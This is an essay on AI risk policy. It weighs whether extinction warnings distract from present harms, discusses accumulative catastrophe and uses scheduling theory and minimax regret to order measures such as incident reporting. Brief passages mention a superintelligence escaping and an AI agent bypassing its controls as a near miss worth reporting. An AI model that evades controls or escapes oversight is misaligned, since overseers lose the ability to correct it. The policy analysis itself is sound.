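People who want to address present harms first often add that warnings of extinction take attention, money and legislative time away from those harms. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a recent version of this argument in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He writes that tobacco companies fought regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of harm, while AI companies warn of enormous future harms, which makes present harms look small and the companies look like the only people able to manage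 the danger.

His evidence is mostly the order of events. A US government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In a September 2023 speech, the Commission's president repeated the extinction warning that company leaders had signed that May, and she later pushed to weaken the AI Act. But the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules more than two years after that speech, so the proposal could have had many other causes. AlgorithmWatch, the advocacy group that published the article, is more moderate in its own position paper. It takes long-term risks seriously but objects to focusing only on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.

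Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

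Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines. The adjusted P values account for the number of hypotheses tested, and an effect with a value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

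| Rating | First test | Repeat in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 in Study 1 (adjusted P < 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1–5) | +0.18 in Study 1 (< 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1–10) | +0.36 in Study 2 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks (1–10) | −0.42 in Study 2 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

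The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk without consistently making them less worried about immediate harms. In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. The only result that favours the distraction claim is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which just missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. Half the participants in Study 2 were British and all of those in Study 3 were American, so an effect among British readers remains possible.

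The experiments can't show what happens when attention is limited. Participants can give every risk a 10, but a legislative committee that spends a day on one bill can't spend that day on another. Five headlines are also very different from years of news coverage and lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise says the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

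*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the argument about those institutional effects into premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives who want to regulate themselves, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that if these effects occur, present harms get less attention.

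Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold, to 25.2 billion dollars, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth. Tobacco and energy executives had plenty of political influence, and they usually played risks down. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. Even if all four effects were real, concern about one danger of AI might increase concern about the others. Swoboda and colleagues do accept some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

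This is a good reason to stop treating distraction as an established fact, but it doesn't prove that distraction isn't happening. The evidence that interest in AI ethics held up and that AI ethics organisations kept their funding comes from a single 2023 analysis of Google searches and grants by Erich Grunewald. Interest and funding might have grown faster without the extinction debate. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The California example is out of date because the state adopted a law on the safety of frontier models in 2025.

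In more recent records from American states, catastrophic risks still don't seem to dominate the AI agenda. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 144 new state AI laws in 2025 and singled out two, in California and New York, as AI safety laws. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law on catastrophic risks. However, Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, written for an organisation that represents start-ups, describes chatbots, children and high-risk uses as the states' main focus that year.

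*Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports from AI committees in 18 states, published between 2020 and 2025. Discrimination appeared in 61% of them. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human interests, though 48% of the research documents used for comparison did. Counts of mentions are a poor measure of effort, and they can't show what the committees would have written if nobody had warned of extinction. Enthusiasm about AI may have competed more strongly for the committees' attention than those warnings did. On government services, the reports earned 83% of the maximum score for discussing benefits and 58% for discussing risks.

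Warnings of catastrophe may not even attract much attention. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 trial by the Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults. Of the AI harms they read about, human extinction did the least to make them willing to act.

Distraction could still happen through a political bargain. In June 2026 six members of the US House of Representatives released a draft bill that would make large developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars of property damage. The same draft would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California would lose its requirement that developers publish summaries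 of their training data, along with part of a law on marking AI-generated content. State laws on how people use AI would survive. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft in September that similarly combined a federal power to block dangerous models with an override of state AI laws.

A bargain like this could protect people against catastrophe but leave them less protected against present harms, and those who worry about catastrophe don't necessarily want that trade. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the House draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its limits on the states, partly because state laws do more for child safety and consumers. Congress could drop those limits and keep the duties on developers, so the conflict comes from how the drafts combine the two, not from addressing catastrophic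 risk.

### Treating AI like other risks

Some authors think it is a mistake to treat near-term and long-term harms as competing. The technology ethicists Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher point out that companies routinely manage very different risks at once. For example, a chemical manufacturer has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for changes that could end its main business in 20 years, and a competent board would plan for both.

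Sætra and Danaher would apply two principles of ordinary risk management to AI. *Proportionality* means the effort spent on a risk should match its level, and *alignment* means the responses to different risks should fit together. An organisation can tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else (such as an insurer) or end the activity that causes it. A government that takes the risk of extinction seriously therefore doesn't have to halt AI. It could tolerate the risk for now and review that decision later.

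This approach is most useful for the strategic part of the dispute, because it separates assessing a risk from the politics of talking about it. Someone can believe that the risk of extinction deserves a proper assessment and also that a particular company raises it for selfish reasons. Like the urgency and consequence grid, this approach also works well where different bodies handle different risks.

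It is less useful when both risks need the same money or staff. Proportionality requires an estimate of each risk, which the two sides dispute, and the risk matrix that Sætra and Danaher suggest can reverse the order of two hazards, as Cox showed. A company also has a board that can end an argument with an instruction, and its members at least share an interest in the company's survival, while citizens may not agree on any comparable goal. Sætra and Danaher admit that some critics would refuse to take part because they consider the choice of which risks to assess political. The two sides might still support the same law for different reasons, without agreeing about the risks.

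### Catastrophe built up from smaller harms

Kasirzadeh (2024) rejects the division for another reason, arguing in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that present harms might build up into an existential catastrophe. In the familiar *decisive* kind of catastrophe, a sudden, large-scale event, such as the escape of a superintelligence, causes human extinction or irreversible decline. In the *accumulative* kind, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes permanent collapse.

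Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals can use networks of hacked household devices to attack infrastructure. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, riots break out among people who no longer trust officials or the news, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into wars. None of the earlier harms would have been enough to cause this outcome alone, but each makes the next one harder to contain.

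One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is much more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread around the world, but societies recovered from it, and the 2040 scenario never fully explains why they couldn't recover this time. Kasirzadeh also gives no probability for accumulative risk and leaves the question of how much damage would be critical to later research.

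*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues for the weaker claim that present harms can make other existential risks worse without being the whole cause of a catastrophe. For example, a population that has learned to distrust every official video would probably respond badly to instructions during an engineered pandemic. The weaker claim is easier to defend because it requires only one plausible link, not a complete path to collapse.

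Even the weaker claim gives someone who cares only about catastrophe a reason to support work on fraud and disinformation, but the strength of that reason depends on numbers nobody has. In the invented example, fraud had an expected harm of 90 and job loss 120, while a catastrophe would cause 10,000 units of harm if it happened. If eliminating fraud also lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would prevent another 10 units of expected harm, and fraud would still rank below job loss. The reduction would have to exceed 0.3 points to change the order, and preventing job loss might also lower the chance of catastrophe.

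The two kinds of catastrophe also call for different institutions. For the decisive kind, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, with international monitoring similar to that for nuclear weapons. For the accumulative kind, she wants a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. She would build both, but a government that can fund only one this year must choose. A decisive catastrophe might leave less time to prepare, but if the government started late on the accumulative kind, the new bodies would have more damage to repair.

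## Turning a ranking of harms into an order of measures

Even if everyone agreed on which harm is worst, a government might still not know which measure to start with, because measures differ in how long they take and how much they achieve. Some reduce several harms at once, and others can't work until another measure is in force.

### Why the worst harm need not get the first measure

In the invented example, job loss had the highest expected harm (likelihood times severity), at 120 units over ten years, compared with 100 for catastrophe and 90 for fraud. Suppose a retraining scheme would remove 10% of the harm from job loss. A duty to report serious AI incidents would remove 10% of the harm from both fraud and catastrophe, because banks and developers would hear about new dangers sooner. Retraining would prevent 12 units of harm and reporting would prevent 19. A planner who can do only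 one should choose reporting, even though it would not reduce job loss, the harm she ranks highest.

Many proposed measures aren't specific to one harm. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) considered several ways to sort 831 proposals, including by the risk each addresses. It found that more of them fitted a scheme based on the stages of an AI system's life and the technical and social structures around it, and it placed 815 of them in that scheme's 23 subcategories.

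The MIT AI Risk Initiative's larger database records which risk each measure addresses, who would carry it out, and at what stage of a system's life. A planner can use it to find candidate measures for each harm on her list. The results will lean towards general measures, because the researchers excluded documents about a single risk or industry. She would also have to estimate lead times and work out which measures depend on others, because the classifications cover neither.

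In *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for the British government, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) looked for measures that would reduce a range of harms, including unforeseen ones, and deliberately avoided comparing the size of different risks. They reasoned that if general-purpose systems keep improving quickly, it may be impossible to predict every harm in every industry, so some measures have to apply early, while developers are still building a system. They recommended reporting to regulators about models, systematic analysis of incidents, and "red lines" to keep autonomous agents out of functions such as power supply and the nuclear deterrent. This is a reasonable way to avoid an argument about which harm is worst, but a government with one small team would still have to put the guide's nine recommendations in order.

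### Smith's rule

To compare measures, a planner needs to know what it costs to wait for each one. The *cost of delay* is the harm that a measure would have prevented during each month it is not yet in force. O'Reilly's *Cost of Delay* credits Donald Reinertsen with introducing the term to software development, where it means the income a company loses if a project is a month late. For an AI measure,

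cost of delay = Σ (harm per month) × (share of that harm the measure prevents),

where the sum covers every harm the measure affects. The ranking of harms determines only the first factor. The second is tractability, and lead time doesn't appear in the formula at all.

W. E. Smith combined cost of delay with lead time in a rule he published in 1956, which Lawler, Queyranne and colleagues (2020), in *Elements of Scheduling*, set out with a proof. Suppose an agency puts measures in place one at a time. Each measure has a cost of delay *w* and a lead time *p*, and comes into force in month *C*. The harm that people suffer while waiting for all the measures is

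total = Σ *w* × *C*.

In an invented example, an agency plans a duty to report AI incidents, rules that make banks check suspicious transfers, and a requirement that developers get approval before they release a powerful model. The total harm from delay is lowest when the agency divides the harm from delaying each measure by that measure's lead time and starts with the measure that has the highest result.

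| Measure (invented figures) | Lead time in months | Cost of delay per month | Cost of delay ÷ lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Fraud rules | 9 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Approval before release | 24 | 8 | 0.33 |

The best order is reporting, then fraud rules, then approval. The measures come into force in months 6, 15 and 39, and the total is (3 × 6) + (4 × 15) + (8 × 39) = 390. Approval prevents the most harm per month but goes last, because starting with it would delay the other two by two years.

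The proof works by swapping neighbouring measures. If the agency moved approval ahead of fraud rules, approval would arrive 9 months sooner and prevent 9 × 8 = 72 more units of harm. Fraud rules would arrive 24 months later and prevent 24 × 4 = 96 fewer units, so the swap would increase total harm by 24 units. Whenever two neighbouring measures are out of order by Smith's ratio, swapping them reduces total harm, so an order that no swap can improve must follow the rule.

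Suppose a second group accepts all these figures except approval's cost of delay, which it sets at 20 because it is more worried about dangerous models. Approval's ratio is then 0.83. This high-estimate group would start with approval, then reporting, then fraud rules, for a total of (20 × 24) + (3 × 30) + (4 × 39) = 726. The two groups want different first measures because of this one number. Approval moves from third place to second once its cost of delay passes about 10.7, and to first once it passes 12.

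They can't resolve the dispute by having the same agency staff work on everything at once. Lawler and colleagues show that interrupting one job to work on another never lowers the total. If the agency split its time equally between reporting and fraud rules, reporting would be ready in month 12 instead of month 6, and fraud rules would still be ready in month 15.

In some decisions of this kind, the severity of the harms doesn't affect the best order. Suppose a model must pass every test before release, and a testing centre runs the tests one at a time, stopping at the first failure. If the tests are independent, the centre can minimise its average testing time by dividing the length of each test by the chance that the model fails it, then running the tests from the lowest result to the highest. Say a hacking test takes 10 days and one model in five fails it, while a pathogen test takes 30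 days and one model in 20 fails it. The results are 50 and 600, so the hacking test goes first. The centre then needs an average of 34 days per model, compared with 39.5 if it starts with the pathogen test. The pathogen test can go second, even though it concerns the worse harm, because a model must pass both tests.

### When one measure needs another

One measure has *precedence* over another when the second cannot work until the first is in place. For example, approval might need incident reporting, because examiners don't know what to test for without a record of how models fail.

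If so, the high-estimate group can no longer start with approval. Its best remaining order is reporting, approval, then fraud rules, with a total of (3 × 6) + (20 × 30) + (4 × 39) = 774. That is 48 more than its best total without the constraint. But both groups now want reporting first, although neither has changed its mind about how dangerous the models are.

Smith's rule still works here if the planner treats reporting and approval as a single job. Together they have a cost of delay of 23 and a lead time of 30 months, so their ratio is 0.77, compared with 0.44 for fraud rules. Reporting goes first for this group mainly because it makes approval possible.

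For the low-estimate group, reporting comes first on its own benefits alone, and only narrowly. If its cost of delay were 2 a month instead of 3, its ratio would fall to 0.33 and this group would start with fraud rules, while the high-estimate group would still start with reporting. The groups would also split over a purely preparatory measure, such as a register that prevents no harm until inspectors use it, because only people who want the inspections would see a reason to put it first. They are therefore more likely to agree on a first step when the measure that other measures depend on also prevents some harm by itself.

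Three measures are easy to arrange by hand, but ten can go in more than 3.6 million orders. Correa and Schulz (2005) explain in *Single-Machine Scheduling with Precedence Constraints* that researchers have proved the general problem, in which some measures must come before others, to be computationally hard, meaning that no known method can solve every large case quickly. But a result that J. B. Sidney published in 1975 gives a good approximation. The planner finds the block of measures that includes everything it depends on and has the highest ratio of total cost of delay to total lead time, puts it first, and repeats the search among the remaining measures. Any permissible order that keeps to these blocks has a total no more than twice the lowest possible.

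The lack of research on which AI measures depend on which others is probably a bigger obstacle for planners than computing power. *Creating a Standard for TAI Governance*, a proposal for organising measures against the risks of transformative AI, found "very little work" on how to combine existing recommendations into one strategy. It draws on about 50 sources and arranges their recommendations under three goals and nine subgoals, with arrows for dependencies. For example, developers need technical means of making AI safe before anyone can establish good safety practice. An arrow means only that one element has significant implications for the success of another, not necessarily that it must come first. The proposal lists a more detailed map of dependencies as a next step. It covers only catastrophic risks, so someone whose first concern is hiring software or benefit decisions would need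 a separate map.

### What the wrong order would cost

The two groups still disagree about what should follow reporting. *Regret* is how far a choice falls short of the best possible choice, as judged on a given view. The table gives the regret for each order when approval has to come after reporting.

| Order | Regret if approval's cost of delay is 8 | Regret if it is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting, fraud rules, approval | 0 | 84 |
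| Reporting, approval, fraud rules | 24 | 0 |

Putting fraud rules second would mean a net loss of 24 units if the low estimate is right. Putting approval second would mean a net loss of 84 if the high estimate is right, because delaying approval by 9 months would lose 180 units, at 20 a month, and bringing fraud rules forward would save only 96.

A planner who doesn't know which estimate to believe can choose the order whose largest possible regret is smallest. This rule, called *minimax regret*, puts approval second here because that limits the largest regret to 24 rather than 84. A planner willing to use probabilities would choose the same order if she gave the high estimate more than about a 22% chance of being right.

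The comparison requires both groups to use the same units. If a unit of harm on the high estimate were worth a quarter of a unit on the low one, the regret of 84 would shrink to 21 and fraud rules would go second. A group could also exaggerate its numbers to make its regret dominate the table. Comparing deaths, rights and money is therefore as much a problem for this method as for a ranking of harms.

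Which measure comes first also depends on whose views the table includes. If a third group, which works with fraud victims, accepted the low estimate for approval but set the cost of delay for fraud rules at 10, it would start with fraud rules.

| Order | Low estimate for approval | High estimate for approval | High estimate for fraud rules | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting, fraud rules, approval | 0 | 84 | 33 | 84 |
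| Reporting, approval, fraud rules | 24 | 0 | 201 | 201 |
| Fraud rules, reporting, approval | 3 | 87 | 0 | 87 |

With this group included, minimax regret ranks fraud rules second instead of approval. Whoever decides which views are serious enough to include can therefore change the result without changing any estimates. Reporting still comes first, although that now leaves the third group 33 units worse off.

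The agency doesn't have to choose the whole order at the start, even though the arithmetic above treats it as a whole. If it begins with reporting, it has six months before it must decide between fraud rules and approval, and waiting that long for more evidence has no downside on either of the original two views. Those six months of reports may show how much fraud there is, but they may provide much less evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened.

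### Deadlines and costs that change

Smith's rule assumes that each month of delay does the same amount of harm. This describes fraud fairly well, since fraud takes money from people at a roughly steady rate. But many people who worry about catastrophe are thinking of a point after which a measure would come too late.

Suppose approval must be in force by month 30. It would be nine months late if fraud rules came second, but exactly on time if approval came second. The low-estimate group therefore has to accept 24 more units of harm, for a total of 414. With this deadline, the two groups agree on the whole order, but approval would be late if reporting took seven months instead of six.

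If the deadline were slightly earlier, the agency would not have time for reporting followed by approval, which takes 30 months. Under Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated AI research, it would have about 25. The agency would have to shorten one of the lead times, start approval without the reports, or accept a weaker form of approval.

If every measure had a deadline and the planner cared only about minimizing the longest overrun, she would use another rule from the scheduling literature and take the measures in order of deadline, regardless of the cost of delay. Some disputes about urgency may therefore be about how that cost changes over time. Two people can rank the harms the same way and still order the measures differently if one thinks of harm as building up steadily and the other thinks in deadlines.

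Smith's rule does have a version for costs that shrink over time. Suppose there is a constant chance *r* each month that a new government will scrap the whole programme, including the finished measures. Later benefits then count for less, and the planner ranks the measures by

*w* / (*e*<sup>*rp*</sup> − 1),

which penalises long lead times more heavily. When *r* is 0.06, reporting scores 6.9, approval 6.2 on the high estimate, and fraud rules 5.6. The high-estimate group would then start with reporting even if approval didn't depend on it, because a quick measure is more likely to be in force before the programme ends.

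Rothkopf and Smith (1984), in *There are No Undiscovered Priority Index Sequencing Rules*, proved that scoring each task separately and sorting by score is guaranteed to give the best order only when delay costs are constant or follow certain exponential curves. Recalculating the scores as work proceeds doesn't help, according to *Dynamic Recomputation Cannot Extend the Optimality-Range of Priority Indices*. If the danger from AI grows in jumps as models improve, scoring measures separately could therefore give the wrong order even if all the inputs were right. A planner would have to compare whole sequences of measures instead, which is easy for a short list.

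### What the model leaves out

The least realistic assumption is that measures come one at a time. Banking supervisors can write fraud rules while an AI institute sets up approvals. If each measure had its own team and approval still had to wait for reporting, the measures would arrive in months 6, 9 and 30. The total would fall from 390 to 294 on the low estimate and from 774 to 654 on the high one. These reductions of 96 and 120 are larger than anything either group could gain by getting its preferred measure placed second. Extra staff don't always shorten a wait, though, because a legislature may sit only on certain days and companies need time to comply.

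With separate teams working in parallel, a long lead time would also become a reason to start a measure at once. When measures must be taken one at a time, a slow measure holds up the rest, which is a reason to put it later. In that case, even the high-estimate group would put fraud rules ahead of approval if approval took more than 45 months.

The model also assumes that the harm each measure prevents doesn't depend on the other measures. In practice, good fraud rules might reduce the need for approval, or a badly run reporting scheme might turn companies against every later measure. The model leaves out the downsides of the measures themselves, so a licensing scheme that kept useful medical software off the market would appear to have none. Minimising total harm also ignores who has to wait. In the order that puts approval second, fraud victims wait an extra 24 months for protection so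 that other people can be safer sooner. Someone who gives priority to those already suffering could object to that order even if they accepted every number in the example.

None of the three measures is a one-off event, either. A law can be in force for years before anyone enforces it, but Smith's rule would count it as finished on the day it took effect. The rule is best used to check an order someone has proposed for other reasons. A planner who wants to start with the slowest measure should be able to say which number in the table justifies it.

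### Planning for many futures

Regret tables become unwieldy when there are dozens of uncertain quantities instead of one. Robert Lempert and others at RAND, an American research organisation, developed *robust decision making* for such cases. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed examining a vast range of plausible futures and designing near-term actions that hold up across them, whereas analysts ordinarily look for the policy that suits their best estimate of the future. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that the search for better predictions can be "counterproductive and sometimes dangerous", and says the aim should be better decisions.

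Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan in each future. They look for the conditions that make it fail, revise the plan, and test it again, discussing the trade-offs with people who have a stake in the decision. In the invented example, they would find that the best order is reporting, then fraud rules, then approval, unless approval's cost of delay exceeds about 10.7. Instead of having to agree on whether the figure is 8 or 20, the two groups could argue about whether it is above or below that threshold, a narrower question that may be easier to answer.

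The method often favours plans that change with circumstances. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, give the example of a safety valve in climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but limits the cost. An AI plan could include similar provisions to relax a rule that proves too expensive or tighten one when tests reveal a danger.

Planners have used these ideas for water supply, coastal flooding and energy. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, describes a study that used minimax regret to decide how much to invest in agricultural research when future population and income were uncertain. But AI governance has nothing comparable to the physical river model that a flood planner can run thousands of times, so its analysts would mostly be varying their own guesses. They would still learn which guesses affect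 the result, but not which possible futures they had left out.

A *robust measure* does acceptably well on every view or forecast taken seriously, even if it is best on none. Incident reporting is the obvious candidate in the example, since it prevents some harm on every view and putting it first is never much worse than the best alternative. Hiring technical staff into government, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, is another. A measure can be worth taking on every forecast without being the one to take first. All three measures in the example prevent harm on all the estimates, and the groups disagree only about when to start each one.

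### Reducing vulnerability

The *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which appeared in December 2026, applies similar reasoning to AI. Three researchers developed it with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé presented it on the OECD's AI policy blog. It advises governments not to rely only on predicting how likely harms are and what impact they would have, but also to make society more resilient by reducing its vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and keeping the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves.

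A hospital is less vulnerable if it can keep treating patients when its computers are down. Keeping its medical equipment and email on separate networks makes a break-in less likely to spread. A government can preserve its capacity to adapt by avoiding a ten-year contract with a single AI supplier.

The argument for starting with vulnerability is that a planner can know a measure helps without knowing the probability of an attack. The *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes a common approach in national security that divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. If the planner multiplies the three, halving a hospital's vulnerability halves the risk, whether the chance of an attack is one in ten or one in 1,000. She may also find vulnerability easier to observe, because an engineer can inspect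 a hospital's network but nobody can inspect the intentions of every future attacker.

The decision still depends partly on probabilities. A planner who can afford to protect either hospitals or banks, but not both, needs some idea of which one criminals are more likely to attack, or how much worse an attack on one would be. Halving a negligible risk may not be worth the cost. The approach is better at identifying useful measures than at putting them in order. It does give a rough reason to start with weaknesses that many threats could exploit, since protecting a power grid helps against an AI agent, a hostile state and a careless technician.

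Like Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience programme, the guide's approach suits fraud and cyberattacks much better than loss of control.

### Whether robust measures are strong enough

A more general objection is that measures every side can accept tend to be mild, such as reporting duties, research and emergency plans. If the worst forecasts are right, these may be far too weak, and a government that spent its first years on them would have wasted the time it had. On the high estimate in the invented example, the lack of an approval scheme results in 20 units of harm a month, and reporting prevents only 3. Scher and colleagues make much the same complaint about resilience.

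The objection holds for plans that require everyone's agreement. If any group can strike out a measure it considers excessive, only mild measures will remain. But minimax regret doesn't give any group a veto. In the table with two groups, it ranked approval second against the wishes of the low-estimate group, because the regret from doing too little was larger than the regret from doing too much.

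Climate research offers a much more detailed example. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 versions of a climate-economy model from the published literature, each with different assumptions about growth, warming, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from heat. They worked out the best policy for each version, then tested all 100 policies in all 100 versions. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reached net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. The policy that maximised average welfare, with every version weighted equally, reached net zero nearly 30 years later.

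The robust policy was stricter because emitting too much carbon caused far more regret than emitting too little. Exceeding the right amount by about 500 billion tonnes caused four times as much regret on average as falling short by the same amount, and the largest regret was about 15 times as high. Across the 100 versions, the robust policy kept peak warming between 1.8 and 2.6°C, while peak warming over all the policies ranged up to 5°C.

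Rennels and colleagues show that a robust plan can be a strict one, but the same asymmetry may not hold for AI. Suppose a halt would prevent 1,000 units of harm if the danger is real, and would lose 200 units of benefit from medicines, income and research whether or not it is. The regret of halting needlessly is 200 and the regret of failing to halt when the danger is real is 800, so minimax regret favours the halt. If the lost benefits are 600, the regrets become 600 and 400, and minimax regret favours carrying on. These numbers are invented, and people who disagree about AI disagree about both the harm a halt would prevent and the benefits it would lose.

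Minimax regret also shares a weakness with ranking harms by their worst case. The planner still needs probabilities to decide which views belong in the table. If someone thinks the danger is a serious possibility, the method is a strong argument against a first stage of only mild measures, but it won't persuade someone who would leave the danger out of the table.

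## Agreeing on a first step without agreeing on the reasons

Someone who considers an AI catastrophe a fantasy won't be persuaded by a calculation that includes one. But they might vote for a law that people who fear a catastrophe also want, because it does something else they care about. Much ordinary law came about this way, even on subjects where nobody had managed to rank the harms.

The US Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for punishing federal crimes, had that difficulty. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) quotes Stephen Breyer, a former member, on why the commission relied on past sentences instead of working out a rational scale. Breyer said the commission couldn't work one out because there were good arguments pointing in opposite directions. He said that if you ranked all crimes by how much punishment they deserve and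 compared your list with your friends' lists, they would not match.

### Incompletely theorised agreement

People can agree on what to do while having different reasons for doing it, which Sunstein (1995) calls an *incompletely theorised agreement*. One person may want to protect an endangered species out of duty to nature, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might yield a medicine. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* describes how people in legal disputes who can't agree on an abstraction turn to something more particular. Officials who can't agree whether future lives count as much as present ones could likewise ask whether an AI company should have to tell a regulator when one of its agents breaks into another company's computers.

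Agreeing on a first step without agreeing on the reasons saves time, and nobody has to renounce a deeply held belief to reach a decision. But the agreement has to be specific. People who all think murder is wrong still disagree about abortion. Legislators have often been able to create a regulatory agency only by agreeing that its rules must be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety". Officials then had to work out what those words required. A promise to make AI "trustworthy" would postpone the argument in the same way.

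The idea resembles what the philosopher John Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) is about how a democracy could stay stable for generations when its citizens hold opposing religious and moral doctrines. Rawls answered that they might all endorse the same conception of justice for society's main institutions, each from within their own doctrine. A Catholic and an atheist, for example, can both believe that it is morally wrong for the state to punish people for their religion. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while it suits everyone's interests.

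An overlapping consensus is about the principles of a whole constitution, while an incompletely theorised agreement can be about a single rule. Sunstein notes that Rawls was more interested in the opposite case, where people agree on abstractions but disagree on particulars. An overlapping consensus must also rest on moral reasons, whereas people can join an incompletely theorised agreement for any reason. A company might support incident reporting because it already has a reporting system and its rivals don't. An incompletely theorised agreement on a first measure is therefore easier to reach than an overlapping consensus, and probably easier to lose.

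Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They recommended it where a disagreement is unlikely to end soon but a shared practical problem is urgent. People who worry about near-term dangers and people who worry about long-term ones could then campaign together while still disagreeing. They suggested four areas: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on tools that let authorities shape what people believe. The near-term group opposes such tools because companies and governments already use them to watch and influence people, while the long-term group fears that a future government could use them to make its own values permanent.

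Their evidence that unity helps is two historical cases. A public quarrel in 2003 between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature and may have lost it influence over policy. The scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to concrete shared goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Both cases are hand-picked, and the nanotechnologists might have had little influence even if they had agreed.

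### Three measures both camps might support

A duty to report serious incidents would give both camps information they lack. People who put present harms first would learn how often software wrongly denies people benefits or helps a fraudster, and victims would have evidence to use in court. People who put catastrophe first would learn about near misses, such as an AI agent that bypasses its controls but does little damage.

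Agreement on incident reporting is harder to keep when the law has to specify who reports, who can read the reports, and which incidents count. Near misses happen at a few AI developers, often before release, and a useful report might explain how the agent escaped, which is a reason to keep it confidential. Wrongful refusals happen at the banks, employers and public agencies that use AI, and their victims need the reports to be public. The threshold for reporting is just as contentious. A duty to report only catastrophic harm would miss almost every fraud and most near misses, even with the fairly low threshold in the House draft bill of June 2026. The OECD's monitor logged about 13 incidents and hazards a day in 2025 from press reports alone, so with no threshold, the important reports could get lost among trivial ones.

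A law could require reports of harm from organisations that use AI and reports of near misses from developers. Both camps might accept such a law, but it would combine two measures, and an agency with a single team would still have to decide which to set up first.

Independent testing, by people who don't work for the developer, covers an even wider range of concerns. One camp wants to know whether hiring software rejects qualified women, the other whether a model can help design a pathogen. Stix and Maas warn against agreements too vague to act on, and give a certification scheme "with safety tests X, Y, Z" as an example of one that is concrete enough. But the camps disagree about which tests those should be. A rule for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would cover the pathogen risk but miss the hiring software, which may be quite small. A rule for sensitive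 uses such as hiring would miss a powerful model that its developer hasn't released.

They would also have to agree on what happens when a model fails a test. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want better evidence but oppose limits on who may build powerful models, could support publishing the results and still object to letting a regulator block the release. Someone who fears an engineered plague would see little value in a test that can't stop a release.

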